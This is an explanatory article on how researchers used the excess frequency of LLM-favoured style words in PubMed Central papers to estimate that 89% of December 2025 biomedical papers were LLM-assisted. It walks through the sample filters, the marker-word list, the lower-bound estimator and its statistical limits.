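# How marker words were used to estimate that 89% of biomedical papers show LLM-assisted writing

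## What was estimated, and from which papers

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict the next word, which enables it to draft, rewrite or translate prose. Scientists took up LLMs soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but they seldom disclose it in their papers. Physics World reported on a full-text analysis of 75,000 papers published since 2023, of which only 76 explicitly disclosed the use of AI writing tools. Researchers therefore have to infer from the prose how common the practice is.

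In August 2026 Lena Holzwarth, Rita González-Márquez and Dmitry Kobak, researchers at Tübingen in Germany and Ghent in Belgium, posted a preprint (a paper made public before peer review) that used marker words to estimate that 89% of open-access biomedical papers dated December 2025 were LLM-assisted. The standard error is 3 percentage points, so two standard errors either way gives a range of roughly 83% to 95%. The estimate is far above earlier ones. According to 王方 (Wang Fang, 2026), in *90%的生物医学论文有AI辅助迹象*, a report for the newspaper China Science Daily, Kobak at first suspected a calculation error and trusted the result only after repeated checks.

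An *LLM-assisted paper* is one in which an LLM wrote or edited some of the text, however little. The term covers both a paper in which a surgeon asked ChatGPT to smooth the English of two paragraphs and one that ChatGPT drafted entirely from a table of results. Word counts cannot distinguish these cases. Andrew Gray of University College London, whom Wang quotes, considers this a general weakness of detection tools, because text that has passed through an LLM looks much the same whether the LLM wrote it or only corrected the grammar. The 89% is therefore a share of papers, and doesn't measure how much of each paper an LLM wrote or the quality of the science.

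LLMs leave a trace because they favour certain words. Human authors have favourite words too, but these differ from author to author and largely cancel out over a hundred thousand papers. A handful of LLMs now work on a great many manuscripts and shift them all towards the same vocabulary. The useful evidence comes from style words, which aren't tied to any particular subject. A paper on kidney transplants needs the word "kidney" but doesn't need "delves" or "crucial". A *marker word* is a style word, such as "underscore", that became much more common in papers after LLMs came into use. Kousha and Thelwall (2025), in *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?*, searched the full texts of biomedical papers for "underscore" and its variants, and found them in about 3% of papers from 2022 and nearly 30% of those from 2025.

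### Judging a corpus without judging any paper

A marker word in a single paper is almost no evidence of LLM use, because people used all of these words before LLMs. For one word set that Holzwarth and colleagues tried, 83% of papers from 2022 already contained at least one of the words. Treating such a word as proof would therefore have wrongly flagged most papers written before ChatGPT had any users. We can still learn a good deal from these words about a large collection of papers, and an example from a grocer's shop shows why.

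Suppose a new cooking app becomes popular, and its recipes nearly always call for fresh coriander. A grocer wants to know how many of her customers use it. She can learn little from a single basket with coriander in it, since plenty of people bought coriander before the app existed. But for years the share of baskets containing coriander stayed close to 20 in 100, and now it is 60 in 100. She can be confident that something has changed the contents of at least 40 baskets in 100, though she can't identify any of them.

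The 60% is the *observed frequency*, the share of documents (here, baskets) that contain a given word, or any word from a given set, at least once. The 20% is the *expected frequency*, the share that would contain it if LLMs did not exist. The difference, 40 percentage points, is the *frequency gap*. Epidemiologists similarly compare deaths in a pandemic year with the number predicted from earlier years. Scimex's *AI Chatbots might be helping to write more than 1 in 10* reports that Kobak and other colleagues adapted the word-counting approach from a public-health method for an earlier study of 15 million biomedical abstracts.

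The observed frequency of marker words can be measured much more reliably than the frequency expected without language models can be estimated. With enough papers, the observed frequency has almost no sampling error. If 95% of 100,000 papers contain a marker word, the standard error is less than a tenth of a percentage point. But the expected frequency "stopped being observable in November 2022", according to a September 2026 preprint on astronomy papers quoted at length in *What Fraction of Astronomy Papers use LLMs?* (telescoper, 2026). Since then it can only come from a statistical model, and the estimate of LLM use can be no better than that model, which has to allow for the possibility that marker words were becoming more common anyway.

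The method estimates a share of papers, so it cannot show whether a particular paper belongs to the 89%. But because it does not classify individual texts, it avoids the errors that detection programs make when they do.

In outline, Holzwarth and colleagues proceed as follows.

1. They start from a list of 379 marker words, which goes back to the earlier work on abstracts.
2. They choose a set of these words and count, for each month or year, the share of papers that contain at least one of them. This is the observed frequency.
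3. They fit a straight line to the same share over five years before ChatGPT and extend the line forward. This gives the expected frequency.
4. They subtract the expected from the observed frequency and divide the gap by the share of papers that would have contained none of the words anyway. (For the grocer: 40 divided by 80, so half the customers use the app.)
5. They repeat this with larger and smaller sets of words, throw out results with too large a statistical error, and keep the highest that remains, on the reasoning that any one set can miss LLM-assisted papers and so come out too low.

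The result is their estimate of the *LLM usage share*, the proportion of papers that are LLM-assisted.

### The papers

The texts come from PubMed Central (PMC), a free archive of biomedical and life-science articles that the US National Library of Medicine (NLM) runs. The library also runs PubMed, a database of citations and abstracts (*PMC FAQs*), whereas PMC holds the full articles. A full paper gives an LLM many more chances to leave a marker word than an abstract does. The library's page *About PMC* lists 11,327,616 articles in the archive for fiscal year 2025.

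Much of that is free to read but closed to bulk processing, because the publishers keep their copyright. The library releases a large part for text mining as the *PMC Open Access Subset*, a collection of articles and preprints under Creative Commons or similar licences. Until the summer of 2026, it repackaged the subset at least twice a year as a "baseline", the term used on its *FTP Service* page, and released additions daily in between. Holzwarth and colleagues used the baseline of 23 January 2026, which contained 7,125,722 papers dated up to 31 December 2025, each in its own file.

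They then cut this set down considerably by removing papers that were not in English or had no date. Where a file did not state its language, they used a language-detection program to identify it. Some files gave only a month or a season, so they dated those papers to the first day of that period.

The strictest filter was on structure. A paper had to have sections titled Introduction, Methods, Results and Discussion, the most common arrangement in the data. The authors accepted variant headings, such as "Findings" for Results and "Experimental methods" for Methods. They merged sections that then had the same title, treated an untitled opening section as the Introduction, and dropped other untitled sections. The abstract and each of the four sections had to be at least 250 characters long, or about 40 words. The authors treated the four sections combined, without the abstract, as the full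 paper. These texts had a median length of 5,156 words.

After these steps, 1,602,404 papers remained, fewer than a quarter of the files. The estimates use the 1,194,287 of them dated from 2017 to 2025.

It seems safe to say that the filters removed most of the recent open-access literature from the sample. For an audit of fabricated references, a team at Columbia University checked 2.5 million research papers from the same Open Access Subset, dated January 2023 to February 2026, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*. That is close to 800,000 papers a year, while Holzwarth and colleagues have an average of about 133,000. The comparison is rough, because the two teams surely counted differently and the average hides growth over the nine years Holzwarth and colleagues covered.

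Three journals published a sixth of the papers: *Scientific Reports* (8.1%), *Nature Communications* (4.7%) and *PLoS ONE* (3.9%). All three cover the natural sciences broadly, so not every paper in the biomedical archive is about biomedicine. The first author's affiliation is in China for about 21% of the corpus and in the United States for about 17%.

Preprints make up 1.8% of the corpus. They come from bioRxiv, medRxiv, arXiv and Research Square, and are in PMC because funders required it. When a journal in the archive later publishes a preprint, the preprint stays, so the same study can appear twice. This hardly matters, because if preprints were as rare in December 2025 as in the corpus overall, removing them could shift that month's estimated share of LLM-assisted papers by at most one or two percentage points, even if their authors used LLMs completely differently from other authors.

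### What the selection leaves out

The sample thus represents openly licensed, English-language research articles that have the standard four sections and appear in an archive with its own admission rules. Applying the 89% to biomedical papers in general assumes that the rest of the literature resembles these articles. Wang cites outside researchers who found the high figure plausible but cautioned that the sample may not represent the scientific literature as a whole.

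Paywalled papers are the most obvious gap in the sample, and they may differ from open-access ones. The analysis of 75,000 papers reported by Physics World found that the use of AI writing tools had grown especially fast in journals with a lot of open-access publishing. If the same is true in biomedicine, an open-access sample overstates the share for the literature as a whole. But the finding is about journals, and a journal's open-access papers may not differ from its paywalled ones. PMC includes many open-access papers from journals that publish both kinds. According to its *Policies* page, a publisher with a Selective Deposit agreement can submit just the open-access articles from its subscription journals.

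The archive's admission rules may have the opposite effect. The library reviews journals' scientific and editorial quality before accepting them, though it exempts some that have already passed its review for the index MEDLINE. If it finds that a publisher has breached established industry practice, it stops collecting that publisher's journals for at least three years. Low-quality journals, which may print a good deal of machine-written text, are therefore presumably rarer in PMC than in publishing as a whole. Some are probably still included, and retracted articles stay in the archive, marked as retracted.

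The filter also excludes papers without the required sections, including letters and editorials. Narrative reviews have no Results section, and neither do typical case reports, which are doctors' accounts of single patients. Read literally, the rule also excludes papers that combine Results and Discussion under one heading, which is common in chemistry. A systematic review with the four usual headings would pass, since the filter selects papers by their sections, whatever their label.

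It is hard to argue that these formats have escaped LLMs. Kousha and Thelwall broke down their count of "underscore" by type of document:

| Type of document | Share with "underscore", 2022 | Share with "underscore", 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Review articles | 4.2% | 44% |
| Research papers | 3.2% | 29.9% |
| Case reports | 1.1% | 27.9% |

Reviews contain the word more often than research papers do, but Kousha and Thelwall point out that this may be partly because reviews are longer. Case reports are usually much shorter than research papers, and in 2022 they contained the word only a third as often, yet by 2025 they had almost caught up. This is weak evidence because it covers only one word, but it suggests that adding case reports would not lower the overall share by much, and might even raise it.

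The mix of journals and countries also matters, because LLM use varies so much between them. An earlier study of abstracts, *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (2024), by Kobak, González-Márquez and two colleagues, found a frequency gap of about 11 points for PubMed as a whole in 2024, 33 points for papers from South Korea in the journal *Sensors*, and 38 points for computation papers from China. Two collections of papers can therefore have quite different overall shares even if similar authors behave identically in both. The 89% applies to the mix of papers that PMC and the filters produced. Its standard error of 3 points covers only the uncertainty in the word counts and the straight-line forecast, so it would be just as small if the sample were badly unbalanced.

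### Papers dated December 2025

Peer review, revision and production commonly take months, so much of the text in papers published in December 2025 was probably written in the first half or the middle of that year, with later changes where reviewers asked for them. Since LLM use was rising throughout the period, LLM-assisted writing was probably more common in the manuscripts scientists were writing in December than in the papers published that month.

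The snapshot appeared on 23 January 2026, just over three weeks after the last December papers, so it missed some that had not yet reached the archive. The library's *Production Data Requirements* give journals four weeks from final publication to supply their content, so a paper published on 27 December or later could arrive after 23 January without breaking the rules. Embargoes don't explain the delay, because although journals may hold back articles in PMC, typically for up to 12 months, the *Policies* page exempts open-access articles.

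Other papers take much longer. *Author manuscripts*, the accepted versions that researchers deposit themselves to satisfy a funder, also enter the Open Access Subset if they carry a Creative Commons licence. *Ending the NIH embargo accelerated public access to funded research* (2026) followed 47,176 articles funded by the US National Institutes of Health and found that access had become faster, but that there were still substantial delays before papers became available in PMC. Many of those articles have no open licence and would never have entered the sample, so delays are likely to be shorter among the papers that could. Fully open-access journals that routinely send every article to PMC are still probably over-represented among the early arrivals. If authors in those journals use LLMs more than others do, the December figure is somewhat too high. Earlier months are less affected because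 their late papers had more time to reach PMC.

If one in five December papers was still missing on 23 January, and only 70% of the missing papers were LLM-assisted, the share for the whole month would be about 85% instead of 89%. The one-in-five and 70% figures are invented and fairly pessimistic. An error of that size would exceed the stated standard error but would not change the general picture.

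Holzwarth and colleagues have published their code, so anyone could run it on a later download, restrict it to papers dated December 2025, and see whether the late arrivals differ from the early ones. The original January snapshot is harder to get because the library removed all its old bulk files in the week of 24 August 2026, according to its *PMC Article Datasets* page. The library now distributes the articles through a cloud service, so anyone repeating the study would have to reconstruct the January collection from there or get a copy from someone who kept one.

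## How the 379 marker words were found

The marker words come from the earlier study of PubMed abstracts, *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, whose final version appeared in July 2025. Other researchers had mostly found LLM-favoured words by having an LLM write sample texts and comparing these with human ones. The results of that method depend on the chosen model and prompts, which may not match those scientists use. Kobak and colleagues instead searched published abstracts for words that had become more common than expected from earlier years, and called these *excess words*.

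The researchers built a table from 15,103,888 English abstracts from 2010 to 2024, with a row for each abstract and a column for each word. A cell contains 1 if the word occurs in the abstract and 0 if it doesn't, so an abstract that uses "crucial" five times counts the same as one that uses it once. The table has 273,112 columns, for words of at least four letters, with separate columns for "delve" and "delves". A word's observed frequency in a given year, *q*, is the share of that year's abstracts that contain it.

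Many PubMed records include text that isn't part of the abstract, such as a copyright notice or a line on how to cite the article. If a large journal began adding such a line in 2024, its words would look like a change in how people write. The team therefore used more than 100 search patterns to remove these lines, changing 286,744 abstracts. The abstracts themselves can also distort the counts when many come from a single journal. For example, "mitogenome" became an excess word in 2016 mostly because of the journal *Mitochondrial DNA*.

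### The expected frequency of each word

The main analysis covered the 26,657 words that occurred in more than one in 10,000 abstracts in both 2023 and 2024. For each of them, the team calculated an expected frequency for 2024 from only two earlier years:

expected frequency in 2024 = f(2022) + 2 × max(f(2022) − f(2021), 0)

Here f is the word's frequency in the year in brackets. If a word rose from 10% of abstracts in 2021 to 11% in 2022, the formula adds two more rises of the same size and predicts 13% for 2024. If it fell from 11% to 10%, the second term is zero and the prediction stays at 10% instead of falling to 8%. The team left out 2023 because LLMs could already have affected it.

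Kobak and colleagues call the resulting estimates conservative because the expected frequency never drops below that of 2022. That is true for words in decline, but two years are too few to establish a trend reliably. If a word had been climbing for a decade and paused in 2022, its predicted frequency is flat, and its later growth looks like excess. This hardly matters for picking out words whose use rose sharply, but it matters more when the prediction has to support an estimate of LLM use. *Most Biomedical Publications Show Signs of LLM-Assisted Writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) instead uses a line fitted to five years.

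The abstract study measured excess by both the frequency gap and the *frequency ratio*, *r*, which is the observed frequency divided by the expected one. Rare words stand out by their ratio and common words by their gap. For example, a word that rises from 0.1% to 1% of abstracts has a ratio of 10 but a gap of only 0.9 percentage points, while a word that rises from 50% to 60% has a ratio of only 1.2 but a gap of 10 points.

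"Delves" had a ratio of 28, meaning it appeared in 28 times as many abstracts in 2024 as projected. But it was still in fewer than 2% of abstracts, so its gap was below two percentage points. "Potential" had a gap of 5.2 points, or roughly 78,000 additional abstracts at about 1.5 million papers a year. Its ratio was much lower because scientists already used the word often. If its expected frequency had been 20%, for example, the ratio would have been 1.26.

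A word counted as an excess word if its gap was above one percentage point or if its ratio was above a limit that depended on how common the word was. In the notation used here, the published formula for that limit is

log₁₀ *r* > (log₁₀ 2 / 4) × log₁₀ *q*

and it appears to lack a minus sign. (The study itself writes *p* for the observed frequency and *q* for the expected one.) For a word in one in 10,000 abstracts, log₁₀ *q* is −4, so the formula as printed admits any word with a ratio above 0.5, even one that had become much rarer. Nearly the whole vocabulary would qualify. With a minus sign on the right-hand side the limit is a ratio of 2, which makes sense of the few hundred excess words that the team reports. The limit then falls to about 1.7 for words in 0.1% of abstracts and 1.4 for words in 1%. For words in more than about 5% of abstracts, the one-point gap is the easier test to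 pass.

### Style words and content words

In 2024, 454 words qualified as excess words. To find out whether that was unusual, the team ran the same analysis for every year from 2013, the earliest year the data allowed. Before Covid, the words that rose most were names of diseases. "Ebola" had a ratio of 9.9 in 2015 and "zika" had one of 40.4 in 2017, higher than that of "delves". But no word had a gap of more than one percentage point from 2013 to 2019. During the pandemic, words such as "coronavirus" and "lockdown" had ratios above 1,000 and gaps of up to 6 percentage points, and the number of excess words reached 190 in 2021.

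The counts for the quiet years are low partly because the team set the cut-offs so that most words before Covid would fall well below them. But the cut-offs can't explain why there were more than twice as many excess words in 2024 as in 2021, or why the words were so different in kind.

To compare content words with style words, the team pooled all 900 words that had qualified in any year from 2013 to 2024, sorted them alphabetically and labelled each one as content, like "masks" or "convolutional", or style, like "intricate" or "notably". The list didn't show the year in which a word had qualified, so the annotators couldn't just label the 2024 words as style. This blinding was imperfect because they could guess the year for some words, such as "remdesivir" and, by then, probably "delves". The annotators discussed doubtful cases and left a few words unlabelled.

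Of the 900 excess words, 51.3% were content words and 45.2%, or about 407, were style words. 379 of these style words were in excess in 2024, so fewer than 30 were in excess only in the eleven years before, which include the pandemic. Almost all the excess words of the Covid years were content words.

Nouns made up 79% of the content words, whereas the style words of 2024 were 66% verbs and 14% adjectives. Fashions in scientific prose normally change, but in the previous decade the frequency of hundreds of style words had never shifted at once.

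The timing of a word's rise and the kind of word it is are still only circumstantial evidence that LLMs caused the rise. In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) ran a separate search for words that had spiked in PubMed abstracts and collected 50 with no obvious explanation in science or world events. When they had ChatGPT-3.5 write nearly 10,000 abstracts, it overused only 21 of the 50. "Mash", for example, had become ten times as common in PubMed abstracts, but ChatGPT did not overuse it.

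The 379 words hold up better in a comparison of this kind. In *Fully Automated Identification of Lexical Alignment and Preference-Stage Shifts*, Juzek, Ming and Hernandez (2026) had models from six families continue the first halves of 42,000 abstracts from 2012 to 2021, then compared the results with the human-written second halves. The models overused 240 of the 291 rarer words on the list, or 83%. Some of that agreement could be chance, because a word with several grammatical uses counted as a match if the models overused any one of them. But new research topics or human imitation of LLMs can't explain the overlap, because the abstracts were written before ChatGPT.

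A few words on the list may not be purely stylistic. Epidemiologists have taken up a method called target trial emulation, which may explain part of the rise of "emulation", and "imbalances" and "optimizing" are also tied to certain subjects. Such words could add papers to the count for reasons unrelated to LLMs, but they are a small minority of the list and affect the count only when a paper contains no other marker word.

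### From single words to 13.5%

The frequency gap for "potential" alone puts the lower bound on LLM use at 5.2% of abstracts. LLMs don't use "potential" in every text, so a group of words should detect more LLM-assisted abstracts. The team therefore measured the frequency gap for sets of words. The words in a set don't need to be independent of each other, because an abstract counts once however many of them it contains.

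There are too many possible combinations of the 379 words to test them all, so the team took two shortcuts. For the *rare set*, they grouped all style words below a frequency cutoff and varied the cutoff to maximize the gap. The largest gap, 13.6 points, came at a cutoff of 2%, which gave 291 words, from "accentuates" to "yielding". For the *common set*, they picked ten words with large individual gaps by hand, adjusting the selection to maximize the combined gap: "across", "additionally", "comprehensive", "crucial", "enhancing", "exhibited", "insights", "notably", "particularly" and "within". Their combined gap was 13.4 points. The average of the two gaps, 13.5%, is the study's lower bound on the share of 2024 abstracts that were LLM-assisted, or at least 200,000 papers a year.

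For comparison, the team applied the same calculation to the words "covid", "pandemic", "coronavirus" and "sars" in abstracts from 2021 and got a gap of 6.9 points. By this measure, LLMs affected about twice as many abstracts in 2024 as Covid did at its peak.

The two sets have no words in common but agree closely, so the result is unlikely to depend on a lucky choice of words. Their agreement is weaker evidence for the projection, because both sets rely on the same two years before ChatGPT. If scientific prose had been about to change anyway, both gaps would be too large.

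The bound also grew as more of the year's abstracts became available. *Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues, 2024), a first version of the study, used abstracts up to March 2024 and found a bound of 10%. The 11 points given above for PubMed as a whole also come from an earlier version than the 13.5% does.

The true share must be higher, because some LLM-assisted abstracts contain none of the words, and others would have contained one even without an LLM. How much higher depends partly on how carefully authors edit. The gap was 7 points for *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell* combined, and 21 points for journals published by MDPI. Authors in the prestigious journals may use LLMs less, or they may be better at deleting the marker words. Kobak and colleagues found the second explanation plausible, so they suggested that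 real use in 2024 was closer to the highest gaps they found in any group of papers, which were above 30 points.

### Why LLMs favour these words

An LLM first learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents, which produces a *base model*. Developers then train it on examples of good answers. In the next stage, *preference learning*, people compare alternative answers and developers adjust the model to produce more of what these people liked. Most of the evidence suggests that the words LLMs overuse come from the later stages, especially preference learning.

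The documents of the first stage are an unlikely source of these words. Juzek and Ward found that ChatGPT used their 21 words far more often than they appear in arXiv abstracts, news texts or Wikipedia. They also tested a popular theory that ChatGPT got "delve" from Nigerian English through raters hired in Africa. They found no sign that the words were especially common in any national variety of English, though their samples were small, about a million words for most varieties.

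Next they compared two versions of Meta's Llama 2, the base version and one that had gone through later training stages. They measured how unpredictable the text was to each version, with lower scores meaning more predictable. The base version scored human-written and ChatGPT-written abstracts almost the same, at 1.62 and 1.63. The later version scored them at 1.05 and 0.89, so the ChatGPT-written abstracts were distinctly more predictable to it. This fits the idea that ChatGPT's style arises after the first training stage, but other features of its prose could produce the same result.

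A first experiment with human raters was inconclusive, partly because people seemed to have grown wary of "delve". Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, repeated it with a better design. They had a Llama model write many versions of the same abstracts, then paired versions containing many of the words that later training promotes with versions of the same length containing few. They left out the most notorious words, such as "delve". They recruited 400 people in the Global South, where AI companies often hire their raters, and kept 4,039 judgements after discarding careless ones. The raters preferred the version with more of the words 52.4% of the time. This preference was slight but statistically clear, and training on very many such judgements could turn it into a strong habit in a model. The reason for the preference is unknown, but the raters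 may have been skimming and taken certain words as a sign of quality.

Juzek and colleagues compared six model families and found that the effect extends beyond Llama. In passages of 50 words, the fully trained models used "crucial" about 5 percentage points more often than humans did, and the base models showed almost none of this difference. For "these", another of the 379 marker words, the difference was 16 points, of which the later training explains about 11. The base models overused "suggest" just as much as the fully trained ones, so the later training doesn't explain that word. The comparison can't fully separate the effect of preference learning from that of the earlier training on example answers. It also excludes ChatGPT, whose recent base models are not public.

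Almost all of the 21 words in the 2024 study were already becoming more common before ChatGPT. LLMs seem to have accelerated a trend among human writers.

### A list from 2024 applied to papers from 2025

If LLMs overuse certain words because of the later stages of training, those words can change whenever a company trains a new model. *Beyond Via* (2026) found that newer LLMs had stopped using "delve" and "intricate", and that GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, didn't use "furthermore" as heavily as other models did. Yet Holzwarth and colleagues applied the 379 words from the 2024 abstracts to full papers from 2025, adjusting only the threshold for choosing which of the words to use.

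They did check that the words still worked as markers. Almost all of the 379 were more common in their collection's 2025 abstracts than in its 2022 abstracts, even though use of the most famous ones had declined. This also makes it unlikely that many words got onto the list through a chance fluctuation in 2024. The check can't reveal missing words, such as those that only newer models use unusually often.

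There are probably a fair number of these. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) found that one group of marker words was declining while another replaced it. In tests of five models, the two vocabularies matched the model's year rather than the company that made it, although five models are too few to be sure. The study warns that a list frozen in 2024 would undercount LLM use in 2026, and it specifically mentions reuse of the English list. For English, *Have Large Language Models Enhanced the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?* (2026) selected a new set of words for 2025. Its best common set was "enhance", "offer", "demonstrate", "address" and "insight", only two of which resemble any of Kobak's ten. With these and 69 rarer words, it estimated that LLMs had influenced 26.9% of engineering abstracts in 2025, up from 15.3% in 2024. Its common set may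 differ from Kobak's because of the field as much as the year.

The marker words were found in abstracts but used on full papers. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) found that the shift in vocabulary extends to the main text, which supports using the list there. But abstracts contain little description of equipment or statistical procedures. If LLMs overuse particular words in such descriptions, a search of abstracts would tend to miss them, and the list would work less well in Methods sections than in Discussions.

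If either omission has any effect, it makes the estimates too low. The effect is probably small for full papers, because one of the older, more ordinary words, such as "these" or "potential", is enough for a paper to count. It is probably larger for abstracts, where an LLM has fewer chances to use a marker word.

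## Turning word frequencies into a share of papers

Holzwarth and colleagues treat the papers of a given month or year as a mixture of two groups: those that an LLM helped to write, and those that humans wrote alone. Four numbers describe how often a marker word appears in such a mixture:

- q is the word's observed frequency.
- p_human is its expected frequency, predicted by the straight line through earlier years. For now we can take it as correct.
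- p_LLM is the share of LLM-assisted papers that contain the word.
- β is the LLM usage share.

LLM-assisted papers make up a share β of the total and contain the word at the rate p_LLM. The others make up 1 − β and contain it at the rate p_human, so

q = (1 − β) × p_human + β × p_LLM

The straight line predicts p_human for all papers, but the equation applies it only to papers written without an LLM. This assumes that authors who avoid LLMs use the word about as often as other authors would have without them.

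Subtracting p_human from both sides gives

q − p_human = β × (p_LLM − p_human)

The left-hand side is the frequency gap. The right-hand side shows that it mixes two things, the number of LLM-assisted papers and how much more often those papers contain the word. If nobody used a word before LLMs, a gap of 10 points could mean that a tenth of papers are LLM-assisted and all of them contain the word. It could equally mean that all papers are LLM-assisted and a tenth of them contain it. To get the LLM usage share alone, we have to divide:

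β = (q − p_human) / (p_LLM − p_human)

### The number nobody can count

We can count q and predict p_human, but we can't count p_LLM because nobody knows which papers are LLM-assisted. One workaround is to have LLMs write sample texts and count the word in those. Figures from *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* show how much the estimate depends on the samples.

The Korean verb for "suggest" appeared in 21.4% of abstracts in 2026, against an expected 5.3%, a gap of 16.1 points. When an OpenAI model wrote 100 abstracts from real titles, 27 contained the verb. When Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 did the same, 41 did. Using these rates for p_LLM in the equation gives LLM usage shares of 74% and 45%, respectively. When the OpenAI model polished 100 existing abstracts, the number with the verb rose from 9 to 11. That 2-point rise couldn't produce the observed gap even if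 an LLM had polished every abstract.

Holzwarth and colleagues avoid the problem by setting p_LLM to 1, its highest possible value, as if every LLM-assisted paper contained the word. This makes the denominator as large as it can be and the result as small as it can be:

β ≥ (q − p_human) / (1 − p_human) ≥ q − p_human

The middle expression is the *corrected bound*, and the one on the right is the frequency gap, which Kobak and colleagues used as their lower bound. When the gap is positive, the corrected bound is at least as high, because it equals the gap divided by a number no greater than 1.

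The preprint illustrates this with the word "these", which appeared in 50% of the PMC abstracts from December 2025, against an expected 33%. The gap is 17 percentage points, so LLMs must have worked on at least 17% of the abstracts. But 33% of abstracts would have contained "these" anyway, so LLMs could raise the count only in the other 67%. Dividing 0.17 by 0.67 gives a corrected lower bound of 0.25, or a quarter of the abstracts.

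The correction accounts for abstracts that would have contained "these" without an LLM, but not for LLM-assisted abstracts that lack the word, of which there seem to be many. Using a large set of marker words, Holzwarth and colleagues estimated that 68% of the same abstracts were LLM-assisted. If that is right, the mixture equation implies that only about 58% of LLM-assisted abstracts contain "these".

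### Papers without a marker word

The corrected bound is easier to understand if we look at the papers that don't contain the word. The gap q − p_human is the same as (1 − p_human) − (1 − q), so dividing it by 1 − p_human gives

corrected bound = 1 − (1 − q) / (1 − p_human)

The *marker-free share*, 1 − q, is the proportion of papers that contain none of the chosen marker words, and 1 − p_human is the share we would expect without LLMs. The formula gives the fraction by which the observed share falls below the expected share. The grocer expected 80 in 100 baskets to have no coriander but found only 40, so half of her customers use the app.

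If every LLM-assisted paper contains a marker word, then humans alone wrote all the marker-free papers. If the share of marker-free papers is half what the earlier trend predicted, then humans alone wrote half of all papers. An estimate of 89% means that the marker-free share in December 2025 was 11% of what the trend predicted.

The preprint doesn't state the two frequencies behind the 89%, but it gives enough to reconstruct a similar case. To compare countries, Holzwarth and colleagues used a fixed set of 251 marker words. At least one of these words appeared in 95% of all full papers from 2025. The resulting estimate of 68% implies an expected frequency of about 84%. So about 16 of every 100 papers were expected to contain none of the words, but only 5 did.

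The frequency gap for this set is about 11 points. It could not have exceeded 16 points even if every paper published that year had been written with an LLM's help, because only 16% of papers would otherwise have contained none of these words. A frequency gap can therefore be small even when LLM use is nearly universal.

In the example, if 8 in 100 papers had been marker-free instead of 5, the estimate would have been about 49% instead of 68%. Anything unrelated to LLMs that slightly changes the number of marker-free papers therefore has a large effect on the estimate.

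### Why a set of words beats a single word

The same formulas apply to a set of words. As the set grows, more LLM-assisted papers contain at least one of its words, so p_LLM approaches 1, the value assumed in the corrected bound.

But p_human rises too, since human authors also use these words. To see which effect wins, we can put the mixture equation into the formula for the corrected bound:

corrected bound = β × [1 − (1 − p_LLM) / (1 − p_human)]

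The fraction compares how common marker-free papers are among LLM-assisted and human-written papers. If they are a tenth as common among LLM-assisted papers, the bound is nine tenths of the true share. The bound's closeness to the true share therefore depends on the ratio between the two marker-free shares, so a p_LLM close to 1 doesn't guarantee a close bound if p_human is also close to 1.

To see what happens as the set of marker words grows, suppose half of all papers are LLM-assisted, and each marker word appears in 10% of human-written papers and 20% of LLM-assisted ones, independently of the other words.

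| Words in the set | Expected frequency | Observed frequency | Frequency gap (points) | Corrected bound | Shift in the bound if the expected frequency is 0.1 points off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 15% | 5.0 | 5.6% | 0.1 points |
| 6 | 46.9% | 60.3% | 13.5 | 25.3% | 0.1 points |
| 20 | 87.8% | 93.3% | 5.5 | 45.3% | 0.5 points |
| 40 | 98.5% | 99.3% | 0.7 | 49.6% | 3.4 points |

The frequency gap is largest for a medium-sized set of words, where it is still well below 50%. As the set grows further, the gap shrinks towards zero because nearly every paper, with or without LLM assistance, contains at least one of the words. The corrected bound keeps rising and ends up almost exactly at the true share. With real words, the bound rises more slowly because they are not independent, and a paper with one marker word often has several.

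The last column shows the drawback. With 40 words, only 1.5% of human-written papers contain no marker words, and a tiny error in that figure shifts the estimate by several points. Saad and Ting (2026), in *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance*, describe this as a limit on every method of this kind: when assisted and unassisted writing are hard to tell apart, a small error in the assumed background becomes a large error in the share, and collecting more papers doesn't reduce that error.

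The choice of words can affect the estimate more than the division does. In the Korean study, at least one of 47 words appeared in 60.1% of abstracts for 2026, against an expected 27.0%, a gap the study reports as 33.0 points. Dividing this gap by the expected marker-free share of 73% raises the estimate to 45%. The study also applied Holzwarth's estimator to the same collection and got 72.1%. The additional 27 points presumably come from a different set of words, one that suits the corrected bound instead of the gap.

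Both changes also contribute to the rise Wang reports for 2024 abstracts, from 13.5% with the old method to 31% with the new one. Part of that rise may also come from the difference in collections, because the first figure is for PubMed and the second is for the smaller PMC collection.

### A lower bound used as an estimate

The algebra gives only a bound, but Holzwarth and colleagues treat the highest corrected bound as an estimate of the LLM usage share itself. They argue that the highest values typically occur when q is close to 1. Since q is an average of p_human and p_LLM, and p_LLM is the larger, p_LLM must then be at least as close to 1, so the bound should be nearly exact.

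I think this argument is incomplete, because p_human is also close to 1 in these cases.

The corrected bound for the set of 251 words was 68%, but a larger set gave an estimate of 77% for the same papers. If 77% is the true share, the bound was nine points too low, even though about 98% of LLM-assisted papers contained at least one of the 251 words. The observed frequency alone can't rule out that every paper was LLM-assisted, since p_LLM would then equal q.

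Saad and Ting write that the estimator is unbiased if the earlier trend is extended correctly. By the formula above, p_LLM must also be 1, or the estimate will be too low. This matters little for the 89% estimate, because the true share can be at most 11 points higher, but lower estimates could be too low by much more. Holzwarth and colleagues also use a simulation with a known true share to support treating the lower bound as an estimate.

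### The standard error

The estimate inherits errors from both of its ingredients. The observed frequency has only sampling error, with variance q(1 − q)/n for n papers. The expected frequency has the error of the forecast, Var[p_human]. To combine them, Holzwarth and colleagues use the *delta method*, which works out how strongly a result responds to a small change in each ingredient. These responses are the slopes of the formula:

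slope with respect to q = 1 / (1 − p_human)

slope with respect to p_human = −(1 − q) / (1 − p_human)²

Each variance then counts in proportion to the square of its slope. The two errors come from different years, so we can treat them as independent and add them:

Var[β] ≈ q(1 − q) / [n(1 − p_human)²] + (1 − q)² × Var[p_human] / (1 − p_human)⁴

The standard error is the square root of this sum.

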